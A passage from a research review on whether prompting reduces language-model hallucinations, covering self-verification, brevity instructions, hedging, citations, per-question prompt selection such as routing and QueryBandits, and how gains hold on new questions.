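### Later tests of self-checking

Newer models have benefited less. In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), a model judge compared Llama 3.1 70B's answers after chain-of-verification with its ordinary ones. The verified answers won only 31–39% of the time on four sets of prompts. Letting the model consult retrieved passages while checking raised its factuality scores by 0.5 to 3.6 points but lowered its win rate to 23–32%. The low win rates may reflect missing detail, or simply the judge's bias toward longer answers.

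*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on chemical facts, with models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. When the models criticised and revised their own answers, errors in formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) rose from 31% to 38%. The revisions corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong. Chain-of-verification did not close the gap for any kind of claim tested.

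A program that looked up claims in chemical databases did much better. When it found an error, it gave the model the correct value, which cut the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%. In another test, the program flagged doubtful formation energies without supplying the right values, and only 46% of the rewritten answers were correct.

The contrast with the 2023 biographies may come from the kind of question. A biography can lose a doubtful claim and still be useful, but an answer about one formula has no other content. Recalling an obscure formula also takes little reasoning and is hard to check from memory. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that self-correction tended to bring a negligible gain or a loss on tasks with both features.

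### When saying less looks like knowing more

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise, neutral and verbose prompts for answers based on retrieved documents. A model judge scored how well the documents supported each answer. The neutral prompt scored highest, and concise prompts scored 0.179 higher than verbose ones. After an adjustment for length, however, verbose prompts scored higher than concise ones. The concise prompts' original advantage over verbose ones therefore came from shorter answers, not from better use of the documents.

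A factuality score can also rise if a model replaces doubtful claims with safe ones that do not address the request. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that FActScore and VERISCORE give credit for such claims. When they excluded irrelevant claims from the scoring, precision fell by 4–15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. In a shortened rerun of one method, precision on biographies rose by 1.1 points while supported claims per answer fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They tested methods that train a model, but studies of prompts commonly use the same measures.

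Selective deletion can be worthwhile. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 long answers with labels showing which of the underlying reasoning steps were reliable. GPT-5 removed or softened content from the unreliable steps, and average precision rose from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. The labels came from web searches, so this result does not show that a model can find its own weak claims.

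Luo and colleagues then trained models to estimate reliability themselves. For Qwen3-8B, this raised a score that combines precision and recall from 65.6 to 70.6, while a method based on abstention lowered it to 30.2. A prompt that made a model omit only its doubtful claims might help similarly, but this result is not evidence that prompting alone would work, because the training changed the model's weights.

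### Brief answers to false premises

Developers often ask for short answers to save time and money. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, measures one risk of doing so. It tested 17 models on questions drawn from satirical articles and similar sources. One question was which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. No such plan exists, but one model named Italy and described a secret agreement between the Italian and French governments.

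The researchers compared neutral system prompts with ones that asked for brevity, such as "answer in a few words". They tested each model with about 430 neutral prompts and 446 concise ones. The concise prompts made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. The affected models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Models with no significant effect included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model.

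In the Giskard post *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Dora (2025) suggests that a good rebuttal needs room to identify the false premise, explain the error and give accurate information. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the scoring also accepted a statement that the event never took place, which fits in a few words. An instruction to answer briefly may also make a model name a country without first checking whether the question makes sense. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

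The example also shows how an answer with fewer claims can be more misleading. The one-word answer "Italy" confirms the whole story in the question. A longer reply might explain that the plan is fictional but give the wrong date for the election. Despite that error, the reader would understand the situation much better. Counting only an answer's explicit claims misses the ones implied by answering the question as asked.

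A brevity instruction also shortens some models' answers more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%. A test of such an instruction should therefore report how much shorter the answers became.

### Editing the request before the model answers

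Another approach is to repair the user's request and leave the answer alone. POaaS, the system by Shim and colleagues for small models, can make three kinds of edit:

- A "Cleaner" fixes spelling and grammar.
- A "Paraphraser" rewrites unclear wording.
- A "Fact-Adder" puts up to three short facts before the request.

The system rejects edits that change the request too much and skips requests that already seem clear. On 500 biography requests, it raised the share of biographies judged free of hallucination by 1.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B (about 7 more biographies) and 5.4 points for Llama 3.2 3B (about 27 more).

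The judge gives each biography a single verdict, which favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with 5 claims has a 59% chance of containing no unsupported claims, while one with 20 claims has a 12% chance. Shim and colleagues report that the edits add about 48 tokens to the prompt, but they do not report the answers' length or recall, so we don't know how much of the gain, if any, came from shorter answers.

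It is also unclear which edits produced the gain. The biography requests had the form "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Under the default rules in the paper's appendix, a cleanly written request like this gets a quality score of at least about 0.95, and the system does not edit requests that score above 0.75 and have few typos, so most of these requests should have reached the model unchanged. Either the experiments used different rules, or something other than the edits caused the improvement.

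If the Fact-Adder did run, it may have supplied facts that the small model lacked. Removing it cut the 3B model's average gain from 2.3 points to 0.5, apparently across the three reasoning tests. The paper does not report the effect of removing it for biographies.

### Do hedges fall on the false claims?

Some prompts ask a model to mark doubtful claims instead of deleting them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses one that tells the model, if it is uncertain, to "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) pairs a prompt containing the same instruction with one that omits it. Such an instruction helps readers only if it adds hedges mainly to wrong answers.

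Models' ordinary hedges do this to some extent. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models short factual questions without asking them to hedge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) examines answers in which one part comes from the model's own knowledge and may include a phrase such as "I believe" or "not sure". The figures for the second study are calculated from its counts.

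| Study | Wrong answers with a hedge | Right answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Sadi and colleagues, five models | 24.7% | 11.1% |
| *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen | 14% | 5% |
| *Don't Pick a Winner*, Llama | 41% | 22% |

Wrong answers contained hedges two to three times as often as right ones, but most wrong answers had no hedge. Sadi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.56 for using wording to detect errors, only slightly better than guessing. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one.

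The models also did not hedge much more when they had a clear reason to. Sadi and colleagues removed essential information from some questions, for example by replacing a named chief with "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. They hedged 27% of these wrong answers, compared with 22% before, a difference that was not statistically significant.

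The strength of a hedge can be more informative than its presence. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, claims marked "not sure" or "possibly" were right about 30% of the time, while those marked confident were right 71% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen. But 67% of Qwen's answers had no such marker, and 59% of those were right.

These results come from short answers or single claims. In a biography, a hedge has to be attached to the right sentence, and a general warning at the start doesn't show which sentences are uncertain. Automatic graders can also miss unusual hedges. For example, a search for "maybe" or "possibly" would not find "1964 is what comes to mind", a hedge included in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

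### References that exist and references that support

A prompt that requires citations can make an answer easier to check, but the model may invent the reference as well as the claim. The false answer about Italy in *Phare* attributes the plan to reports from *Le Monde* and other news outlets, which makes the story more convincing.

Testing a citation prompt therefore requires checking both whether each cited source exists and whether it supports the claim next to it. If 10 claims each have one citation, and 8 of the sources exist but only 5 support their claims, then 80% of the references are real but only half of the claims are supported. Neither FActScore nor *Phare*'s misinformation score measures these two rates, so an improvement on either score would not show that the references are sound.

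Supplying the documents makes it easier to check that a citation is real, because a program can confirm that the cited document is among them. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) combines document retrieval with chain-of-verification. Its system answers each verification question from retrieved documents, searches again if confidence is low, and flags claims it cannot verify so that the user can judge them. Checking that a citation supports the claim still requires reading the passage, since a real document on the right subject may not contain the claim.

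## Does a prompt chosen for each question work better than a fixed one?

A fixed prompt can help with some questions and hurt with others. Step-by-step prompts, for example, corrected some of GPT-5.1's answers but introduced about as many errors. A program that matched the prompt to the question could keep the gains and avoid the losses. Models trained to make this choice have beaten the best fixed prompt in several tests, but a model that was only told to choose did not. QueryBandits, a system that learns which rewording suits each question, reports a gain of 8.5 percentage points, but judging from its tables, a scoring error may account for the whole gain.

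### When choosing can help

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts, and answers 30 questions correctly with both. A method that always chose the better prompt for each question would get 70 right: those 30, plus 20 that the model gets right only with the first prompt and 20 only with the second. A method that ignored the question would get about 50, however it divided the questions between the prompts. To do better, a method needs to use something in the question that predicts which prompt will work.

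*Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (2023) expresses the difference as two goals. If s(q, p) is the quality of the answer to question q under prompt p, then

- a fixed prompt is the single p with the highest average s(q, p) over all questions, and
- a per-question prompt is the p with the highest s(q, p) for each q.

Perfectly choosing a prompt for each question can never do worse than using the best fixed prompt, but real selection methods make mistakes. If one prompt is much better than the others overall, a few bad choices can outweigh the gains from good ones.

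Different prompts succeed on different questions. *Dynamic Strategy Planning for Efficient Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Parekh, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked which band had more members, Letters to Cleo or Screaming Trees. The model correctly named Letters to Cleo when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it listed four members for each band and answered "same".

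### Ways to fit a prompt to a question

| Design | What varies between questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Template by question type | The instruction | A calculation gets "Think step by step", and a simple question gets no extra instruction |
| Similar examples | The solved examples in the prompt | A question about invoices brings up earlier questions about invoices |
| Routing to a strategy | The whole procedure | The software searches the web for some questions and not for others |
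| Learned rewording | The question itself | A program learns when to replace vague pronouns and when to simplify the grammar |

Choosing a template by question type needs only a list of types and an instruction for each, but the type doesn't show whether the model is likely to answer correctly. For example, an instruction to answer directly may suit "Who directed this film?" when the film is famous, but an instruction that allows the model to abstain may suit the same question when the film is obscure.

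In query-dependent prompt optimization, a trained model either ranks existing prompts for each question or, as in *QPO* (2024), writes a new one. On language-understanding tasks with Llama-2-7B, QPO's prompts did 7.2% better on average than those from other methods. The advantage fell to 3.3% when every prompt also contained six solved examples, probably because the examples already showed the model what to do. *TRPrompt* (2025) also trains a model to write an instruction for each question, but in mathematics. Neither kind of task tests whether a tailored instruction prevents false claims about facts the model lacks.

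These methods also need a way to judge which prompts are good. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) notes that many rely on feedback written by a language model, which can be unstable, and that others need a separate scoring model or access to the answering model's internal states.

Retrieving similar examples doesn't require training the answering model. *Query Suggestion for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Dynamic In-Context Learning* (Spaeh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a system that answers questions from company data. When the system can't answer a question, it suggests a similar one that it can. A model first removes specific values from the question, so "How many invoices were processed in September 2021?" becomes a question about invoices in any period. The system then finds past questions with a similar meaning, each labelled answerable or unanswerable with an explanation,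 and adds them to the prompt. When near-identical past questions have conflicting labels, the system approximates a majority vote.

The suggestions were more relevant and more often answerable than those from a prompt with fixed examples. This is evidence that retrieved examples help a model recognise the limits of its tools, but the study didn't test whether they make answers more accurate. The labels come from the system itself, so a question can count as answerable because the system once gave a plausible but false answer. The vote removes such mistakes only if they are rare among similar questions.

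### Routing to a strategy

Chen, Zheng and Cui (2025), in *When and How to Augment Your Input*, trained a small language model, BERT, to send each question down one of five paths:

- Answer directly.
- Reason step by step.
- Rewrite the question, usually as several simpler ones.
- Search the web and answer with the results.
- Warn the model that the question probably exceeds its knowledge, and ask it to say so if it can't answer.

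To create training data, they tried the first four paths on each question and labelled it with the fastest one that gave a correct answer. If all four failed, they used the fifth as the label. For example, when GPT-3.5 was asked who plays the doctor in the first season of *Dexter*, it wrongly named Julie Benz when answering directly. It correctly named Tony Goldwyn when reasoning step by step, so the question got the step-by-step label.

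The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy when every question took the same path, and when the router chose.

| Path | AmbigNQ | HotpotQA | MMLU-STEM | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42.7% | 31.8% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| Step by step | 44.6% | 38.0% | 65.3% | 32.8% |
| Rewrite | 44.8% | 44.6% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Search | 49.2% | 42.5% | 63.3% | 50.3% |
| Router's choice | 56.9% | 50.9% | 78.6% | 52.3% |

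Routing beat the best fixed path on all four sets of questions, by 2 to 13 points. The gain was smallest on PopQA, whose questions about obscure subjects mostly need a search. With GPT-4o on PopQA, routing got 57.6% of questions right, compared with 55.2% for searching every time. It improved speed more, taking 5.2 seconds per correct answer instead of 13.7.

The advantage depends on how well the router predicts. The router in the table chose the labelled path 74% of the time. A larger version of BERT did so 65% of the time, perhaps because there was too little training data for its size. With the larger model as the router, accuracy on PopQA fell to 48.5%, below the 50.3% from searching every time.

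The scoring makes it hard to tell what happened to the errors. An output counts as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, which favours longer outputs over those from the direct prompt, which limited most answers to ten words. "I don't know" and a false answer both count as wrong. The fifth path is meant to replace false answers with admissions of ignorance, so accuracy can't show whether it worked. If the model declined 250 of the questions sent there, the score would be the same as if it had answered those 250 falsely. Chen and colleagues do not report abstentions separately.

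### Choosing needs training

Parekh and colleagues built DyPlan, in which the answering model, Llama-3-8B, chooses among four strategies for each question: answering directly, reasoning step by step, splitting the question into smaller ones, and reading three passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned the model on records of which strategies had worked on past questions. In an extended version, the model also checks its answer and tries another strategy if it judges the answer wrong.

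The next table gives F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, from 0 to 100. The last row shows the score from choosing a strategy for each question with hindsight, taking one that gave the right answer whenever any did.

| Set-up | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve for every question | 48.6 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| DyPlan | 47.6 | 46.0 | 19.8 |
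| DyPlan with self-check | 48.5 | 49.6 | 20.4 |
| Choice with hindsight | 60.5 | 60.2 | 23.0 |

DyPlan was clearly more accurate than always retrieving passages on one set of questions, slightly more accurate on another, and no more accurate on HotpotQA. It retrieved passages for only 48% of the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA and 76% in HotpotQA, so it retrieved less often even where accuracy did not improve. Without retrieval as an option, DyPlan beat the best remaining strategy by 2.9 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and by only 0.3 on the other two sets.

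DyPlan's gain required fine-tuning. When the strategies were only described in a prompt, the model retrieved passages for 97% of the 2WikiMultihopQA questions and scored 40.6, almost the same as with a plain retrieval prompt (40.4). Adding examples to the prompt lowered the score to 37.0. Without fine-tuning, the model apparently could not identify which strategy a question needed.

Even with the self-check, DyPlan scored about 11 to 12 points below the choice made with hindsight on two of the sets, which suggests that better choices could bring much larger gains. The achievable gain is smaller than that gap, though, because four attempts at a question give the model four chances at a lucky guess, which no chooser could predict.

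On HotpotQA, the self-check did only somewhat better than rejecting answers at random. The model rejected 8% of its answers, and 80% of those were wrong, but about 64% of DyPlan's answers there failed to match the reference exactly. The check caught about a tenth of the errors.

Like accuracy in the routing study, F1 doesn't distinguish an abstention from a false answer. Parekh and colleagues warn that retrieving less often may increase hallucination, since answers based on documents tend to contain less of it.

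### How QueryBandits chooses a rewording

Cho and colleagues designed QueryBandits for models whose weights developers can't change. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. Each rewording is a machine, and the payout is the quality of the answer. For each question, the system goes through six steps:

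1. GPT-4o marks 17 features of the question as present or absent.
2. A policy (a rule for choosing) uses these features to select one of five rewordings: paraphrase, simplify, disambiguate, expand, or clarify terms.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the question in that way.
4. GPT-4o answers the rewritten question.
5. The software compares the answer with a reference and calculates a reward between 0 and 1.
6. The policy updates its estimate of how well that rewording works for questions with those features.

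| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Structure | Unclear references such as "that one"; several subordinate clauses |
| Purpose | Mismatch between question and task; hidden assumption; indirect request |
| Vocabulary | Rare words; negation; superlatives; words with several meanings |
| Style | Verifiable answer; too much detail; call for an opinion; ambiguity |
| Content | Clear aim; explicit constraints; named entities; need for specialist knowledge |

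GPT-4o marked 1,000 questions five times each, and about 99.3% of the marks agreed, though marks this stable could still be wrong.

The reward has three parts:

reward = 0.6 × judge + 0.3 × fuzzy match + 0.1 × word overlap

The judge is a model that scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0. The fuzzy match measures how similar the answer's text is to the reference, and word overlap is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. An answer that the judge accepts, with a fuzzy match of 0.8 and an overlap of 0.5, gets a reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.89. The two text measures give partial credit for near misses, which helps the policy learn. Compared with human labels on 1,000 answers, the reward had an AUROC of 0.973, so it separates correct answers from wrong ones very well.

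However, the reward does not separate abstentions from false answers. If the reference is "Jon Fosse", both "I don't know" and "Haruki Murakami" get 0 from the judge, and whichever looks more like "Jon Fosse" gets a slightly higher reward. Training on this reward therefore does not teach a policy to prefer abstaining to giving a false answer. Cho and colleagues define a hallucination as a response with a low reward, so an abstention also counts as one.

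The best policy uses Thompson sampling. For each rewording, it keeps an estimated weight for every question feature and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. When a question arrives, the policy draws a random value for each weight from its plausible range, adds up the values for the features present, and picks the rewording with the highest total. Suppose that "Who got it in 2023?" has two features, an unclear reference and a constraint. If the draws give 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 for disambiguating and 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 for simplifying, the policy disambiguates. A reward of 0.95 then raises the weights for disambiguating such questions and narrows their range. The weights for the other four rewordings stay the same because those rewordings weren't tried on this question. The random draws make the policy try uncertain options early and settle on the better ones later.

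The learned weights suggest some plausible rules for choosing a prompt. Simplifying worked best for indirect requests and worst for questions with superlatives, where it may remove the comparison. Clarifying terms suited questions with rare words. Cho and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations and not as causal effects.

Some of the features may indicate how hard a question is more than which rewording it needs. Ambiguity lowered rewards by about 15 to 18 points whichever rewording the policy chose, and a clear aim raised them by 15 to 18. A feature that shifts the rewards for all five options by nearly the same amount does little to help the policy choose between them.

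### What the published gains measure

Cho and colleagues tested the policies on 16 sets of about 1,050 questions each, drawn from 13 benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy they report for GPT-4o and the win rate, the share of questions where a policy earned a higher reward than leaving the question unchanged. EXP3 is another bandit method.

| Policy | Uses the 17 features? | Accuracy | Win rate |
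|---|---|---|---|
| No rewording | No | 0.681 | – |
| Always paraphrase | No | 0.682 | 44.9% |
| Always simplify | No | 0.682 | 50.1% |
| Always expand | No | 0.619 | 27.2% |
| Thompson sampling without features | No | 0.722 | 81.7% |
| EXP3 | No | 0.756 | 86.5% |
| Thompson sampling with features | Yes | 0.766 | 87.5% |

No fixed rewording improved average accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Expanding every question hurt accuracy, lowering it from 0.735 to 0.553 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. The best learned policy raised average accuracy by 8.5 points.

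The abstract reports larger margins, of 42.6% over paraphrasing and 60.3% over expanding. These are differences between win rates (87.5 − 44.9 and 87.5 − 27.2), not shares of the errors that the policy removed. In accuracy, the policy beats paraphrasing by 8.4 points and expanding by 14.7.

A policy can also win without correcting an error, since a slightly closer match to the reference's wording is enough. With no rewording, GPT-4o was wrong on about 32% of the questions, yet the best policy "won" on 87.5% of all questions. So on more than half of the questions, it must have beaten an answer that was already right.

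The test includes only questions that GPT-4o could already answer. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o answered its original wording correctly and got one to three of five paraphrases wrong. They then gave the policies a paraphrase instead of the original, so any gain is the recovery of an answer that the paraphrase had obscured. The test therefore covers errors the model makes despite knowing the answer, and it can't show whether rewording helps when the model lacks the fact.

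The rule also largely determines the starting accuracy. If the software picks one of each question's five paraphrases at random, GPT-4o should answer between 40% and 80% of the chosen paraphrases correctly, and the reported accuracy of 0.681 is within that range. Restoring the original wording would correct nearly all the errors.

Ordinary users also ask questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the wording. If one question in five were as sensitive to wording as those in the test, and rewording had no effect on the rest, a gain of 8.5 points would shrink to 1.7.

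For the same reason, the scores are not comparable with ordinary benchmark results. Cho and colleagues list their best result on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, 88.8%, alongside published scores such as 54.2% for a method that edits the internal activity of Llama-2-7B. The two systems use very different models and answered different selections of questions.

### A gain that choosing cannot explain

In the table, EXP3's average accuracy is 0.756, compared with 0.682 for the best fixed rewording, and it beats all five fixed rewordings on each of the 16 sets. This is puzzling because EXP3 doesn't use the features, so it can't match a rewording to a question. Like the chooser that didn't use the question in the example with two prompts, it should do no better than the best fixed rewording, apart from small chance differences.

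Cho and colleagues do not explain why policies without the features are more accurate than fixed ones. They write that these policies effectively settle on a single rewording in 13 of 15 runs and behave much like fixed ones. If so, their accuracy should be similar too. A figure in the appendix shows less settling, with the most-used rewording typically chosen in 40–60% of trials. But random variety wouldn't raise accuracy either, because it would average the good rewordings with the bad.

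Another table in the appendix lists regret, the difference between the reward a policy earned and the reward it would have earned by choosing the best of the five rewordings for each question. The best possible reward depends only on the questions, so if accuracy here means average reward, accuracy plus regret should be the same for every policy. The regrets below are averages of the 16 published values and differ slightly from the averages printed in the paper.

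| Policy | Accuracy | Regret | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewording | 0.681 | 0.144 | 0.825 |
| Always paraphrase | 0.682 | 0.143 | 0.825 |
| Always expand | 0.619 | 0.207 | 0.826 |
| FTPL (a third bandit method), without features | 0.668 | 0.166 | 0.834 |
| Thompson sampling without features | 0.722 | 0.147 | 0.869 |
| EXP3, without features | 0.756 | 0.163 | 0.919 |
| Thompson sampling with features | 0.766 | 0.153 | 0.919 |

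The sum is constant, as it should be, for the policies that never vary their choice. It is about 0.094 higher for the two most accurate policies. On the ARC-Challenge questions, the sum for Thompson sampling with features reaches 1.005, although no reward can exceed 1.

The excess closely matches a bonus that the researchers use elsewhere. One of their measures, the exploration-adjusted reward, adds up to 0.1 per question for policies that vary their choices:

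bonus = 0.1 × H

H is the entropy of the choices, a measure of variety that is 0 if a policy always picks the same rewording and 1 if it picks all five equally often. If it picks one rewording for 40% of the questions and each of the other four for 15%, H is about 0.94 and the bonus is 0.094.

The published accuracies of the learned policies most likely include this bonus. That would also explain why FTPL, whose sum suggests that it nearly always made the same choice, shows no gain. Subtracting the best policy's regret from 0.825 gives an estimate of 0.672 without the bonus, slightly below the 0.681 for no rewording, so the reported improvement would disappear.

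Two other inconsistencies in the paper fit this explanation. In the main results, the best policy has about 40% less regret than no rewording, but in the appendix it has slightly more regret than no rewording. The policy's high win rate would also make sense if the bonus was counted in that comparison, because a policy with a bonus would win every tie.

Cho and colleagues attribute the higher regret of their feature-based policies to early experiments that lead to higher final accuracy. That could be true of a policy that learns from the features, but it can't explain EXP3's score. Counting each policy's correct answers, based on the judge's verdicts alone, would settle this.

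The paper describes no separate test set for these accuracies. It mentions a held-out set for tuning the policies' settings, but the scores appear to come from the same stream of questions on which the policies were learning. A policy chooses each rewording before it receives the reward, so the reward for a question can't influence how that question is reworded. But the scores don't show how a finished policy would perform on new questions. The updates also require a reference answer for every question, which a system in ordinary use wouldn't have.

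### Why the original questions needed no rewording

In other runs, Cho and colleagues kept the benchmarks' original wording and added a sixth option, which was to leave the question unchanged. The policies that used the features soon chose that option most of the time, and rewording rarely improved accuracy. In an earlier version of the work, *QueryBandits for Hallucination Mitigation*, Cho, Watson and colleagues (2025) write that the policies chose it "almost exclusively" on many of the benchmarks.

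The researchers suspect that GPT-4o has memorised the benchmarks, whose questions are widely available online. If so, a question's exact wording may cue the memorised answer, and rewording the question would remove that cue.

A simpler explanation is that many of these questions were already clear, because people wrote and checked them before publication. Rewriting them leaves little to disambiguate or simplify, and each rewrite risks changing the meaning. The way questions were selected could also explain the result. The paper doesn't report whether these runs used only questions that GPT-4o had already answered correctly in their original form. If they did, rewording could hardly have improved the answers.

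Clearly worded questions written after the model's training ended would help separate these explanations. If the policies still tended to leave them unchanged, memorisation could not be the reason.

*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. In this paper, a model rewrites benchmark questions using background text that doesn't contain the answer. Rewriting raised accuracy for most combinations of model and benchmark and rarely lowered it. If the models had depended heavily on memorised wording, accuracy should have fallen more often, although the added detail may have made up for such losses. The rewritten questions also worked better than the original questions preceded by the same background text, so the improvement did not come from the extra information alone.

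The paper suggests that the questions that did not benefit may have been absent from the training data, or may have required more reasoning and less recall. The first explanation is almost the reverse of the view of Cho and colleagues, who expect rewording to help least with questions the model has memorised, so the role of memorisation remains unclear.

### Predicting when to leave a question alone

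If rewording helps some questions and harms others, a method that picks a prompt for each question has to recognise which ones to leave alone. Studies of search engines suggest that this is difficult. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting worsened the ranking of the retrieved documents for 35.3% of 648 financial queries. A program trained to predict these cases had an AUROC of 0.593, and 0.547 and 0.612 on two other sets of queries, all close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

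At its best setting, the program caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of its warnings were right. Warning about every query would have been right 35.3% of the time. The results are also optimistic, because one of the program's inputs used information about which documents were relevant, and a working search engine would not have that information.

The benefit of rewriting may also shrink as models improve. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), rewriting tended to help weaker search models and hurt stronger ones, and every method tested made the best model worse. The paper suggests that rewrites can add unnecessary or wrong details that dilute the original request. Finding documents differs from answering questions, but step-by-step prompts showed a similar pattern, helping small models much more than the leading ones.

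Choosing a prompt also takes extra computation. QueryBandits uses a median of 493 tokens per question, including 110 to mark the features and 162 for the judge, compared with 16 for the original question and 70 for the answer. The extra step doesn't have to make the system slower. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) trains a model to choose how to rewrite reasoning questions in several languages. Its method had the lowest average response time of those compared, with a median of 4.2 seconds, because the rewritten questions led to shorter outputs.

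## Do the gains last with new questions, subjects and models?

A prompt that reduces errors in a test may reduce them less in everyday use, because users ask different questions and developers replace the model. Prompts tuned on one set of questions usually keep part of their advantage on new ones, but some do worse than the prompts they replaced. Most of the evidence is about accuracy, often on tasks other than question answering. Few studies count hallucinations after moving a prompt to new questions, subjects or models.

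Researchers call a difference between the conditions of development and use a distribution shift. Four kinds matter here.

| What changes | Example | Why the gain may shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Users write hurried questions with typing errors, unlike the clear ones in the test | A prompt tuned to one style may not suit another |
| Subject | A prompt developed on film trivia meets questions about tax law | The model may know less, or the answers may take another form |
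| Share of unanswerable questions | Half of the test questions have no answer, but only one in twenty does in use | An instruction to abstain has fewer errors to prevent |
| Model | The developer switches to a newer model | The new model may follow the instruction differently or no longer need it |

Several of these changes can happen at once. A company that gives its trivia assistant to the tax department changes the subject, the wording and probably the share of unanswerable questions. A test has to vary one of these at a time to show which matters. QueryBandits illustrates the effect of wording, because rewording rarely helped when Cho and colleagues restored the benchmarks' original questions.

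### Testing a prompt on questions it has not seen

In a fair test, the developer finalizes the task-specific prompt before seeing the new questions. The model answers the old and new questions with both this prompt and a plain one, and the developer counts how many answers in each set change between correct, wrong and abstained. These counts show whether a prompt that turned mostly errors into abstentions on the old questions also turns many correct answers into abstentions on the new ones.

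*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) comes close to this design. GPT-5 revised prompts for two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, in up to three rounds. The software chose the prompt that scored best on a validation set, without using the separate test set. In the 17 runs that produced a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on the test questions. The test gain was about a third smaller even though both sets came from the same benchmarks. Some loss is normal, because picking the highest score favours prompts that happened to do well on the validation questions.

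The table shows five of the nine combinations of benchmark and model. The last two columns count test questions.

| Benchmark and model | Validation change | Test change | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 | 8 | 9 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 Mini | +20.0 | +2.0 | 7 | 6 |
| Competition mathematics, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 | 3 | 4 |
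| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | +5.5 | +2.0 | 31 | 23 |
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 Mini | +23.3 | +26.3 | 10 | 0 |

The privacy prompt, which makes a model remove personal details from a request, kept its full gain and caused no new failures. On hearsay law, GPT-4o-mini's results changed on 17 of 49 questions, for a net loss of one correct answer. The question sets are small, so the 12-point gain in hearsay validation represents only three questions. The mathematics prompt was tested on the clearest shift, from 2022–2024 problems to 2025 problems, but lost only one question out of 30. None of these counts separates wrong answers from abstentions.

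Mitra and Mahmud also show why the prompt must be frozen before testing. Accuracy reached 95.3% when they let the optimizer learn from the test questions, compared with 73.4% when they withheld those questions.

### The same kind of request in different words

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) gives an idea of how much wording can matter, though it studied computer code, not question answering. It gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, such as one to use a software package that does not exist. The models should have pointed this out, but they invented something in 54% of their responses and refused in 31%.

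Each request came in one of ten framings. Models fabricated most often, 64% of the time, when the request sounded like routine work ("For our internal docs, write a short example"). The rate was 44% for "Quick question, how do I" and 43% for "I'm learning". The gap of about 21 points has a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points. Requests that mentioned a deadline or a boss had rates in between. Each request had only one framing, so the rates come from different requests, but the order of the framings stayed the same after adjustment for the type of request. Testing every request in every framing would give a firmer estimate.

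Differences between requests explained 34% of the variance in outcomes, and differences between models explained 15%. Requests differed in what they asked for, not just in their wording. Models were misled by 94% of the requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages but only 14% of those with a misspelled real name. The rest of the variance comes from particular models failing on particular requests, and from chance. These percentages would change with a different selection of models or requests.

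Dasu and colleagues did not test an instruction to abstain, but their results suggest how a developer could misjudge one. A warning about nonexistent packages would have almost no errors to prevent if the test used only misspelled names, but many if it used only invented packages.

### A new subject

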